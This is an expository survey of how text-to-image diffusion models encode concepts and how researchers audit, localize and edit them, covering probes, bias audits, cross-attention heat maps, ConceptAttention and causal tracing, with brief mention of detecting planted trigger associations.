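# Finding and Fixing Concepts Inside Text-to-Image Diffusion Models

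## How these models make images, and what debugging one would require

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022 with weights that anyone could download, made the method widely available. Much of the research on how such models work has used Stable Diffusion and its successors.

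A text-to-image model stores what it has learned about pizzas, the colour blue or a particular painter's style across hundreds of millions or billions of unlabelled numerical weights. Researchers want to know which concepts a model encodes, where a concept is any property of an image that people can name, such as an object, a colour, a style or an attribute of a person. Part of the motive is practical, since the models put colours on the wrong objects, repeat social stereotypes and produce images that their makers do not want. Some researchers judge a model only by its images, while others examine its internal parts. A newer line of work trains sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as sums of a few learned directions. Researchers also use concept bottlenecks, layers whose units stand for named concepts and through which generation has to pass.

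### One prompt, from words to pixels

Stable Diffusion 1 uses three components to turn a prompt such as "a blue pizza on a table" into an image. *What the DAAM* (2022) describes them as a text encoder, a network that removes noise (the denoiser), and an autoencoder that translates between pixels and a compressed form of the image. The denoiser is by far the largest. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives its size as about 860 million parameters, compared with 123 million for the text encoder.

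The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It splits the prompt into words or pieces of words and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each. There are always 77 vectors, with padding in the unused places. Because the encoder processes text from left to right, the vector for "pizza" carries some information about "blue". So does the vector for "table", which is one possible reason a table might come out blue.

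Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved the process into a smaller space, called the latent, from which a decoder can reconstruct the picture with little visible loss. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion 1 uses a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, or 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432 pixel values. Generation starts with a latent full of random numbers, called noise. A researcher who keeps those numbers fixed can change one other thing, run the model again and attribute the difference in the image to that change.

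The denoiser learned its job from real pictures with captions. In training, the computer takes the latent $z_0$ of a picture and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ in proportions that depend on a step number $t$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the step number and the encoded caption $c$, and predicts the noise. Training lowers the average squared error, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$. Generation uses the network in the same way, although there is no original picture under the noise. The network estimates the noise, a sampling rule removes part of it, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the network. Rombach and colleagues give a range of 25 to 1,000 such steps for earlier models; some recent ones need four or fewer.

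The words enter through cross-attention. At each of several layers, every position in the image grid produces a query vector, and every word produces a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ standing for the length of a key, the layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ scores how well each position matches each word. The softmax turns a position's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the position then receives the weighted average of the words' values. A position in the middle of where the pizza will appear might take most of its average from "pizza" and "blue", and one near the bottom edge from "table". Anyone with access to the model can print out these weights as a map, which made them an early target for people trying to interpret the model.

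One more operation has a large effect on the result. Left to itself the denoiser follows prompts rather loosely, so most systems exaggerate the prompt's influence by classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blank out the condition at random, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without it. During generation they run the network both ways at every step and combine the two predictions:

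$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Many implementations use the equivalent form in *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), which starts from the prediction without the prompt and adds $s$ times the difference between the predictions with and without it, where $s = 1 + w$. If the network predicts 0.30 for some number with the prompt and 0.20 without it, then a scale of 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, which is well above both predictions.

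Stronger guidance improves image quality but reduces variety. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three overlapping clusters of points. As guidance gets stronger, the clusters move apart and each one shrinks. This matters when looking for the cause of a fault, because a model that draws nearly the same blue pizza from every starting noise may have learned much more variety than its images show. Lowering the guidance scale is an easy way to check.

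After the last step, the decoder converts the latent into pixels in a single pass.

### Two kinds of denoiser, and where to get inside them

In Stable Diffusion 1 and SDXL, the denoiser is a U-Net. It shrinks the grid in stages, processes it at its coarsest, and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Most of its layers are convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the step number is added inside the convolutional blocks, while the prompt enters through cross-attention.

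A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and passes them through a long stack of similar blocks, without the shrinking and enlarging. It treats each patch as a token, much as a language model treats a word. Some of these models, including PixArt and SANA, still use cross-attention to bring in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention, in which words and patches form one sequence and attend to each other.

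Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* that this difference affects how researchers can intervene. Every cross-attention layer in a standard U-Net receives the same fixed vectors from the text encoder, so a researcher can give one layer the vectors of a different prompt and leave the other layers' inputs unchanged. With joint attention, each block rewrites the word vectors before passing them on, so by the tenth block it makes little sense to paste in fresh vectors from the text encoder. Staniszewski and colleagues therefore use activation patching, in which they run the model on a second prompt, store the keys and values that the words produce at one layer, and use them to overwrite the corresponding keys and values while the model generates an image from the first prompt.

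Researchers can read activations, the numbers a layer produces while the model generates one image, at many other places. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, gives access to the text encoder, the U-Net, the latent between steps and the decoder. In a U-Net, a researcher can choose a block in the shrinking half, the middle or the enlarging half. In a diffusion transformer, the options are the patch vectors or the word vectors after any block. For either architecture, the researcher also chooses a denoising step and, under guidance, the run with the prompt or the run without it. Two papers that report on "the activations" of the same model may therefore describe quite different numbers.

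### Predicting a concept, using it, changing it

Suppose a researcher has picked a place to look and wants to know whether the model represents "blue" there. The usual tool is a probe, a simple model that learns to predict the concept from activations. If the probe is right 99% of the time on new images, it is tempting to say that the researcher has found where the model keeps blue, and that adjusting those numbers will adjust the colour. But that runs together three claims:

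1. The activations allow someone to predict the concept.
2. The model uses that information when it draws the image.
3. Changing the activations changes the image as intended, and changes nothing else.

A toy layer with three activations is enough to show the difference between them. The last two columns of the table show how raising each activation by one changes the image.

| Activation | Value if the prompt contains "blue" | Value otherwise | Blueness of the pizza | Blueness of the table |
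|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | no effect | no effect |
| B | 1 | 0 | +5 | +3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +5 | no effect |

Probes on A and B are both perfectly accurate, and no amount of probing could tell the two apart, because they take identical values on every prompt. But only B affects the pizza's colour. Nothing downstream depends on A, so setting it to zero leaves the picture exactly the same. Cases like A can easily arise in real networks, since attention copies information about the whole prompt into many positions and later layers need not use all of it.

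Setting B to zero removes the blue from both the pizza and the table, so the second claim holds but the third fails. A probe cannot detect C, because C never varies in normal operation, but forcing it up to 1 produces a blue pizza on an unchanged table. Successful steering (changing activations to add, strengthen or weaken a concept) is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how the model works without intervention.

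Testing the second claim requires an intervention, preferably one that keeps activations within their normal range. Staniszewski and colleagues did this for text inside images. Using prompts such as a sign bearing a given word, they patched one attention layer at a time to try to change the word, then read the result with text-recognition software. In DeepFloyd IF, a U-Net model, one layer out of 22 stood out. Patching it lowered the character overlap with the original word from 0.55 to 0.26 and raised the overlap with the new word from 0.24 to 0.48. They found one such layer among 24 in Stable Diffusion 3 and three among 70 in SDXL. In each model, these layers contain under 1% of the parameters.

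This is good evidence that those layers help to decide which word appears. Staniszewski and colleagues call the parameters solely responsible for the text, which seems too strong, because the experiment shows where the choice of word enters the network, and the rest of the network presumably still has to draw the letters. Their work also illustrates the third claim. When they patched too many layers of SDXL, Japanese characters appeared on a robot's chest in one image and a fish disappeared from another.

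Prakash and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they tried to add spectacles to people and characters drawn by SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. They trained a small intervention on about a thousand prompts, paired with and without spectacles, and applied it in different parts of the U-Net. It worked in the shrinking half for the cartoon lion Simba, but it worked best in the enlarging half for the film pirate Jack Sparrow. In that second case, a standard score of agreement between image and prompt also dropped from 0.32 to 0.25. Two examples from a demonstration are weak evidence, but if the right place to intervene depends on who is in the picture, an intervention that works for one prompt may not work for the next.

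### What would count as debugging

Debugging an image model, like debugging a program, means detecting a fault, finding its cause, repairing it without doing new harm, and verifying that the repair holds. Programmers would not consider a program debugged if they had only noticed that it crashes or hidden the error message.

Suppose the model generates an ordinary pizza on a blue table for the pizza prompt. One such image might be due to chance, so detecting a fault means generating images for the same prompt from, say, a hundred different starting noises and counting how often the colour appears on the wrong object.

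The error could have several causes. The text encoder may have blurred which noun "blue" belongs to, or cross-attention may have applied the colour to the wrong region. The guidance scale may be too low. The training pictures may also have included so few blue pizzas that the model tends not to draw one, whatever the prompt. These explanations lead to different predictions. For instance, if the encoder is the cause, replacing its output with vectors that clearly link "blue" to the right noun should fix the image without changing the denoiser.

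The repair should act on the cause and leave red pizzas and blue tables as they were. Verifying it requires prompts and starting noises that were not used to design it, including some chosen to break it.

This standard is demanding, and it is possible to meet only part of it. Someone who rewords the prompt until the pizza turns blue has fixed the image without finding what caused the error. A researcher with an accurate probe for misplaced colours can, so far, only detect them.

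### Which models the evidence covers

Most of the evidence comes from a few models with public weights: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, SDXL, and fast variants such as SDXL-Turbo. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) tripled the size of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, mostly by adding attention blocks, and gave the model a second text encoder. Fewer studies cover the transformer models FLUX, SANA and PixArt.

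As of late 2026, these models are old or small. Qwen (2025), the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, has since released Qwen-Image, an open-weight diffusion transformer with 20 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1. Its successor, Qwen Image 2.1, has only 7 billion parameters and runs on a consumer graphics card, according to *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026). Researchers could run the same kinds of experiment on models like these as on SDXL.

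Other designs depart further from the pizza example. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 has no separate text encoder and no autoencoder; one transformer handles pixels and words in a shared space. Methods that rely on a fixed set of text vectors, or on a compressed latent, would need rethinking for such a model. The Chinese outlet 快科技 (2026) reported in *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* that the model ranked second in the world on a public leaderboard in June 2026. The ranked version is commercial, but the company has also published an open model from the same series.

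OpenAI held first place on that leaderboard with a model whose architecture is not public. In a safety document on image generation in GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) disclosed that its older DALL·E was a diffusion model and that the new system was autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, each piece conditioned on those before it. The company later declined to say what kind of model powers Images 2.0, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers training data and safeguards but does not describe the architecture. People now make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

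Outsiders cannot read or patch activations in these systems. They can only collect images and infer from them how the systems work. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) tried to infer GPT-4o's architecture this way, by training a classifier to distinguish the output of diffusion decoders from that of autoregressive ones and using it to work out which kind GPT-4o contained.

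## Judging a model by the images it produces

An auditor can test any system that accepts prompts by studying the images it produces, even without access to the model's internals. This measures what users receive, including the effects of the company's prompt rewriting and filters. The method doesn't depend on how the model stores concepts, so an auditor can use the same test to compare a U-Net, a transformer and a system of unknown design.

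*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 systems in this way, including closed ones from OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI. The prompts asked for people of various occupations and ethnic groups and never mentioned looks. For all 23 systems with enough human ratings to make the comparison, raters found the generated faces more attractive than photographs of real people. A smaller audit, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), found that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 mostly draw white, light-skinned people when the prompt doesn't specify race or skin tone, but differ sharply in which gender they draw by default.

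### Turning images into counts

Both audits started with a property to measure. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, wanted to find associations that nobody had thought to look for. Their method, Concept2Concept, begins with a set of prompts, which the auditor writes or samples from real use. The model generates several images for each prompt. An open-vocabulary object detector, which can name things outside a fixed list, then lists the concepts in every image and draws a box around each one.

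The rest is counting. The frequency of a concept is the share of all images that contain it. To measure stability, the auditor works out this share separately for each prompt, takes the standard deviation across prompts and divides it by the overall frequency. A result near zero means that the concept turns up whatever the prompt, and a large one means that particular prompts trigger it. Co-occurrence is the share of images that contain both of two concepts. Because the number of pairs grows quickly, Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest sifting them with measures such as lift, which compares the observed co-occurrence with what chance would give:

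$$\text{lift}(c,c') = \frac{P(c,c')}{P(c)\,P(c')}$$

Suppose an auditor generates 100 images for each of two prompts and the detector reports the following counts.

| Concept | "a blue pizza on a table" | "a pizza on a table" | All 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Blue pizza | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Blue table | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Blue pizza and blue table together | 20 | 0 | 20 |

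"Pizza" has a frequency of 1 and a variation of 0. "Blue table" has a frequency of 0.2, and its shares for the two prompts are 0.4 and 0, so the standard deviation is 0.2 and the variation is 1. Something in the first prompt evidently triggers it. Blue pizzas and blue tables appear together in 0.10 of the images, compared with 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 expected by chance. The lift is therefore about 1.7, which suggests that the two tend to appear together.

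That conclusion would be wrong. Among the 100 images for the first prompt, the share expected by chance is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and the actual share is 0.20, a lift of about 0.8. When the prompt asks for blue, the colour tends to appear on one object or the other. The pooled figure is high only because half the prompts contained the word "blue". An auditor who mixes prompts should repeat the calculation within each prompt before drawing conclusions about a pair.

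Abdel Magid and colleagues tried the method on models and on datasets. In images of people exercising, roughly 60% of those for "jogging" showed a woman, and about 80% of those for "running" showed a man. When they asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a person with a disability", nearly every image contained a wheelchair. For "a limb difference", the people usually wore shorts, and the co-occurrence counts linked shorts with sticks. The sticks looked like branches and may have been poorly rendered crutches. An auditor working from a checklist written in advance would probably not have looked for them.

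Abdel Magid and colleagues made their most serious finding in Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of prompts and the images that users preferred. Developers use it to score and tune image models. In samples from the collection, words for girls and women appeared together with words for nudity. When the researchers followed this up, they found sexualised images that the prompts had not requested, and child sexual abuse material. The collection's makers had filtered it with a list of keywords, but many of the offending images came from innocuous prompts. The makers took the dataset offline when the researchers told them.

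The method also exposed obvious mistakes in a synthetic copy of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The "turnstile" category contained pictures of a band called Turnstile, and the category for "redbone", a breed of hound, contained pictures of people.

### Recovering a concept that the prompt leaves out

Some associations are deliberate. An attacker can fine-tune a model so that it always produces a bald man in a red tie when prompted for a president writing a speech, but behaves normally on other prompts. *AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that such an attack costs 10 to 15 dollars. Users may not notice the attack because the images match their prompts well.

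Zheng and Fang (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, try to recover the missing description by search. Their auditor has the ordinary prompt $x$, a set of images $I$ generated from it, and a separate copy of CLIP, the model that matches text with images. The auditor cannot see the image model's weights or activations. The search looks for ten tokens (words or pieces of words) which, when added to the prompt, make it match the images as closely as possible. The score for a candidate $c$ is the average similarity between CLIP's vector for the extended prompt and its vector for each image:

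$$S(c) = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\cos\big(f_{\text{text}}(x, c),\, f_{\text{img}}(i)\big)$$

For the president, adding "red tie" should raise the score. The search, called EmbGA, starts from up to 4,000 random candidates and pairs the better ones as parents. It blends each pair's word vectors, moves some of the results towards random words, and replaces each vector with the nearest real token. A new candidate replaces the parent it more closely resembles if it scores higher than that parent.

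To test this without tampering with a model, Zheng and Fang had Midjourney generate 500 images for each of six cases, using prompts that spelled out the concept. They then gave the search only the ordinary prompt and the images. The test therefore shows how well the search describes a concept known to be in the images. In a real attack, the concept might appear less consistently.

Even so, the results are weak. A language model graded each recovered token as 1 if it stated the concept, 0.5 if it hinted at it and 0 if it was unrelated. EmbGA averaged 0.088, the best of seven methods but equivalent to less than one clearly relevant token in a string of ten. It did best on an elderly Chinese man or woman eating noodles (0.209), where it found words such as "grandfather" and "ageing". It scored 0.038 on the bald president with the red tie. These grades do not directly measure a success rate,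 but a reviewer would often struggle to name the concept from such strings. Zheng and Fang recommend treating the strings as candidate descriptions.

With only 100 candidates instead of 4,000, the method's average fell to 0.034. CLIP also gives high scores to some strings that mean nothing to people, so a higher-scoring answer may not be more readable. The score rewards anything visible that the prompt omits, so a desk or a microphone might score as well as the tie. Comparison with images from an untouched model would help to separate the tie from such objects, but the auditor in this setting has no such images.

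Asking a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, seems to work much better. Cai and colleagues altered Stable Diffusion models in 17 ways and had a vision-language model look for suspicious patterns in the images. Given ten images, it identified the planted feature with 91.6% accuracy on average and 73% for facial features. An earlier detector, OpenBias, reached 31.1%. The test was favourable because people had removed ambiguous images and the prompts already contained the trigger words. In practice, an auditor would have to use the trigger words by chance, such as "president" and "writing" in the same prompt, for the planted feature to appear.

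### When the judge is wrong

All these methods depend on software to identify what an image contains. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared five detectors on the same images and found large differences in the concepts reported. They preferred Florence-2, partly because it reported the most distinct concepts, although that count can include concepts that aren't in the image. Detectors of this kind also miss artistic style, which belongs to the whole image and can't be marked with a box.

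An accurate detector may not stay accurate. GenEval, a popular test of whether images match their prompts, finds objects with a detector trained on photographs and identifies their colours with CLIP. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected over 23,000 human judgments to check the original test.

| Model | GenEval's score (%) | Human score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
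| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval underrates Gemini by almost 18 points and ranks it behind Qwen-Image, although people slightly preferred Gemini. Papers often report gains of only two or three points on this test. According to *DynEval* (2026), one reason for the errors is that GenEval's detector often misses plainly visible objects.

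Vision-language models avoid some of these problems but have their own. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) used two of them to score how stereotyped images were. One ranked a stereotyped image and its counterpart in the opposite order from human raters in 12 cases out of 100, and the other did so in 16. Cai and colleagues used three such models to measure how much planted gender bias remained after a rival repair method, and got 55%, 0% and 95%, a spread so wide that any single figure is nearly useless.

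Automatic measures seem to make the worst errors on closed models, which outsiders can judge only by their images. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), an automatic judge agreed with human annotators 92.7% of the time on open models but only 69.5% on proprietary ones, so the researchers annotated the images by hand. Similarly, when Alvero and colleagues studied Midjourney, their automatic measures showed the gap in attractiveness between generated faces and photographs shrinking by more than half from version 6 to version 8, while human raters saw it grow. An audit of a new closed model therefore needs people to check at least a sample of the images.

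### Prompts that nobody tried

An audit also tests only the prompts it includes. Many studies of stereotypes use bare prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) placed 92 occupations in related and unrelated settings, such as a doctor exercising in a park, and generated 66,240 images with four models. Typical clothes, tools and demographic traits generally persisted in unrelated settings, and some became more concentrated. Their automatic labels classified every dancer generated by SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image as female in every setting.

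Small changes of wording can matter more than the setting. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, found that adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. They also tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned to remove bias, which produced 49% men on prompts written by people and 76% on prompts from an automated search. The search relied on probes that read the model's activations, so it can't be used on closed systems. However, a language model told to write biased prompts reached 73% without the probes, so someone without access to the model's activations could have found most of the hidden skew.

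*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that an image model handles poorly, without examining the model's internals. A language model proposes prompts and lists different scenes that each could describe. The method scores how poorly the generated images cover those scenes and creates new prompts from the worst cases. For "a photo of a nurse", it showed that three models generated mostly women, that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made most of its pictures grey, and that FLUX often added masks.

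Searches like this make a clean result more convincing, but they cannot prove that a concept has been erased, because an untested prompt might still produce it. Rare attributes may also never appear in a sample of ordinary size, so a method called RAIGen looks for them in the activations instead.

### Causes, repairs and checks

We can know that a model associates disability with wheelchairs without knowing why. Alvero and colleagues could not tell which change made Midjourney's automatic scores fall, because each release altered the training data, tuning, filtering and architecture at the same time.

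An outsider can sometimes narrow down the cause by changing one input. Cohen and colleagues kept the starting noise fixed and varied the guidance scale in three Stable Diffusion models, and stronger guidance gave more biased images. Other causes can't be tested from outside. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied newer models that use a language model to interpret the prompt, under standing instructions that the user never sees. Removing those instructions weakened the gender associations in the text vectors, which are produced before the denoiser starts. Text decoded from those vectors agreed with the images on demographic attributes a modest 64% of the time, but the effect of removing the instructions is good evidence that part of the skew begins with them. Park and colleagues then reduced the skew by rewriting the instructions for each prompt, without changing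 the image generator, which someone who had only the images might have retrained by mistake.

Defenders of outside auditing can reply that the images do the harm. Alvero and colleagues had 570 people assess job candidates. Those who had seen AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness rated candidates with ordinary photographs as less trustworthy and less worth hiring. The candidates lose out whichever component of the model is responsible. Some models can also be repaired without finding where the association is stored. Cai and colleagues retrained their altered models to favour alternatives to the features they had detected, and the planted features fell from around 90% of images to between 12% and 20%, depending on the judge. The retraining did require access to the weights.

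This reply is right about detecting faults and checking repairs. Both require looking at the images, even when the repair was designed by studying activations. The check needs fresh prompts and a different judge from the one that guided the repair. Otherwise, a model may pass by exploiting the first judge's errors. For repairs, an outsider without the weights is mostly limited to rewording prompts, filtering images and reporting bad data. In the pizza example, an audit can establish that 40 of 100 tables come out blue and, later, that they no longer do. Finding out whether the text encoder or cross-attention introduced the colour requires examining the model's internals.

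## Reading concepts from attention and other parts of a trained model

A researcher who has a model's weights can look for the parts that handle a given concept. Much of this work assumes that a trained model already contains parts whose roles people can describe, such as an attention head that mainly responds to colours or a layer that sets the artistic style. If so, researchers can understand the model without retraining it or attaching anything to it. The earliest attempts used the cross-attention weights.

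### Heat maps for words

Each cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion contains several heads, which do the same calculation in parallel with different queries, keys and values, and all of them run again at every denoising step. The method in *What the DAAM*, called DAAM, adds up the weights to make one heat map per word. Because the layers use grids of different sizes, it first enlarges each grid to the size of the image:

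$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{h} \tilde{F}^{(i)}_{t,h,k}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde{F}$ is the enlarged weight that links position $(x,y)$ to word $k$, in layer $i$ and head $h$ at step $t$. For the prompt "monkey with hat walking", the method produces separate maps for "monkey", "hat" and "walking". To turn a map into an outline, it keeps the pixels whose values are at least a set fraction, such as 40%, of the map's highest value.

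The researchers generated 100 images from ordinary captions with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and outlined the objects by hand. They scored each map by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area the two cover together. For 80 common types of object, the maps averaged 64.8%. A map covering the whole picture would score 20.4%, and the best model trained on human outlines scored 84.0%. People also rated the maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives as roughly "good" on a five-point scale.

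The maps also gave some clues about errors. When a prompt named two similar things, such as a giraffe and a zebra, the model drew both in 52% of images, compared with 61% for dissimilar things. The maps of the two words also overlapped about twice as much as for dissimilar things. But this overlap could be a result of the failure rather than its cause, because when the model draws only one animal, both words have only that animal to match.

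Another experiment showed that a heat map leaves out part of a word's effect, because it shows only the cross-attention weights and not the value vectors, which carry the content. The prompt was "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". The researchers kept all the weights fixed and changed "rusty" to "metallic" or "wooden", and the shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. Conversely, a word with large weights and a value vector near zero would have a bright map and almost no effect. So if the map for "blue" covers the table in the pizza example, there is reason to suspect cross-attention, but confirming it would require changing the weights and seeing what happens to the table, as some methods for correcting misplaced colours do.

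### Rewriting a concept as a mixture of words

DAAM can only map words that are in the prompt. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, wanted to find out what else the model associates with a concept. Their method, Conceptor, builds a substitute for the concept from the roughly 50,000 tokens in the text encoder's vocabulary:

$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

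Each $w_i$ is the vector of a vocabulary token, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight, computed by a small network. Training adjusts that network until the mixture helps the denoiser reconstruct 100 images of the concept, while a penalty favours mixtures dominated by a few tokens. The final mixture contains 50 tokens.

To explain a single image, Conceptor removes one token at a time and generates the image again from the same starting noise. If the new image is nearly identical according to CLIP, the token stays out. For one picture of a snake, only "twisted" and "gecko" remained. In a picture of a painter, removing "Monet" made the painting disappear, although the prompt hadn't mentioned Monet. For "crane", reducing the weight of "stork" changed the shape of the machine, which suggests that the bird had influenced it.

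Across 188 concepts, images from the mixtures resembled the original images more closely than those from six other methods. This shows that a mixture can replace the original word, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when a prompt contains "snake", because the text encoder then receives the vector for "snake" and need not break it down into "twisted" and "gecko". Chefer and colleagues describe the mixtures as the model's internal representation of a concept, but it seems safer to treat them as hypotheses to test. The Monet result, for example, is a reason to check whether ordinary pictures of painters imitate Monet's style.

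### Scoring attention heads

DAAM also adds up the attention maps from all heads, which hides any differences between the heads. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2025) scored each of the 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 34 concepts, including colour, material and animals. A language model supplied ten words for each concept.

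While the image model generated 2,100 varied images, the researchers repeatedly picked one word per concept and calculated how strongly each head would link that word to the unfinished image. At each denoising step, the concept with the highest average weight earned one point for that head. With 50 steps per image, the points for each head totaled 105,000. A concept's head relevance vector lists its points from all 128 heads, scaled so that the average is 1.

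To test the scores, Park and colleagues disrupted the heads one after another by multiplying their attention weights for the prompt's words by −2. In one image of a copper object, the copper look was gone once they had disrupted the 11 heads most relevant to material. When they started with the least relevant heads, it remained until they had disrupted 71. In the larger SDXL, which has about 1,300 such heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads when they started with the most relevant and after 711 when they started with the least relevant. The difference between the two orders is good evidence that the scores pick out heads that matter for the concept. Attention weights are never negative in normal operation, so the disruption puts the network in an unusual state, but it does so in both orders.

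The scores can also correct misread words. Stable Diffusion often draws lavender plants when the prompt uses "lavender" as a colour. To correct this, Park and colleagues multiply each head's weights for that word by

$$r_h = 2\,\text{HRV}_{\text{colour}}(h) - \text{HRV}_{\text{plants}}(h)$$

A head with the average score of 1 for both concepts keeps its normal strength, since 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. A head that scores 3 for colour and 1 for plants becomes five times as strong. One that scores 0.5 for colour and 3 for plants is multiplied by −2, which reverses its effect. In a test of ten commonly misread prompts with ten images each, human judges found that misreadings fell from 63.0% to 15.9%.

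That is a large improvement, but ten prompts is a small sample. The method also requires a person to notice the misreading first and specify both the intended meaning and the wrong one. Park and colleagues suspect that the misreading begins in the text encoder. If so, their method corrects its effects at a later stage without fixing the cause.

*Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) also produces heat maps, but it combines attention maps selectively instead of averaging all of them as DAAM does.

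### Concept tokens in a diffusion transformer

In FLUX and other models with joint attention, a researcher can't get a map for "sky" just by adding the word to the prompt, because that would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding extra tokens for the concepts. A token for "sky" goes through the same layers as the prompt's words, using the same weights. It receives information from the image patches and the other concept tokens but passes none to the patches or the prompt's words, so the image is exactly what it would have been without the extra tokens.

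The method then compares the output vectors that an attention layer produces for the patches, $o_x$, with those for the concepts, $o_c$:

$$\phi(o_x, o_c) = \text{softmax}(o_x o_c^T)$$

Each patch divides a total weight of one among the listed concepts. The final map averages the results from several layers.

Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on photographs in which people had outlined the object. They added noise to each photograph, ran it through FLUX, and gave the method the object's name along with background concepts such as "grass". The table gives the intersection over union between the maps and the outlines, in per cent.

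| Method | Model | Photographs with one main object | Photographs that may contain several |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.0 | 51.4 |
| Cross-attention weights | FLUX | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 11.0 |

The new maps are clearly better, especially at separating several objects. The comparison within FLUX is the most informative, because DAAM ran on a different model. It suggests that attention outputs, which include the value vectors, show where objects are better than the attention weights alone. However, finding an object's location in FLUX's activations doesn't show that FLUX uses that information to generate the object.

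### Restoring and replacing activations

Localization studies intervene on a model to find the parts it actually uses. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing from research on language models. They run Stable Diffusion on a prompt such as "a bicycle in the style of Van Gogh" and save the activations. In a second run, they add noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", which spoils the style. They then repeat the noisy run with one layer's activations copied from the first run. If the style returns, they count that layer as causal for the prompt.

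In the U-Net, many layers could restore a concept, and which ones could do so depended on the kind of concept. The first self-attention layer, in which image positions draw information from one another, could restore a style but not an object, a colour or an action. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the subject, worked for every kind of concept.

Basu and colleagues used this result to edit the model. They replaced one weight matrix $W'$ in that layer with the matrix $W$ that minimises

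$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|W k_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda \|W - W'\|^2$$

The vectors $k_i$ come from captions with the old concept, and $v_i$ are the outputs the new matrix should produce for them. The second term keeps the new matrix close to the old one. The solution comes from a formula and takes under a second to compute. After one such edit, the match between pictures of the US president and a caption naming Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while the match with Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same kind of edit in the encoder's other 11 self-attention layers didn't produce the intended changes.

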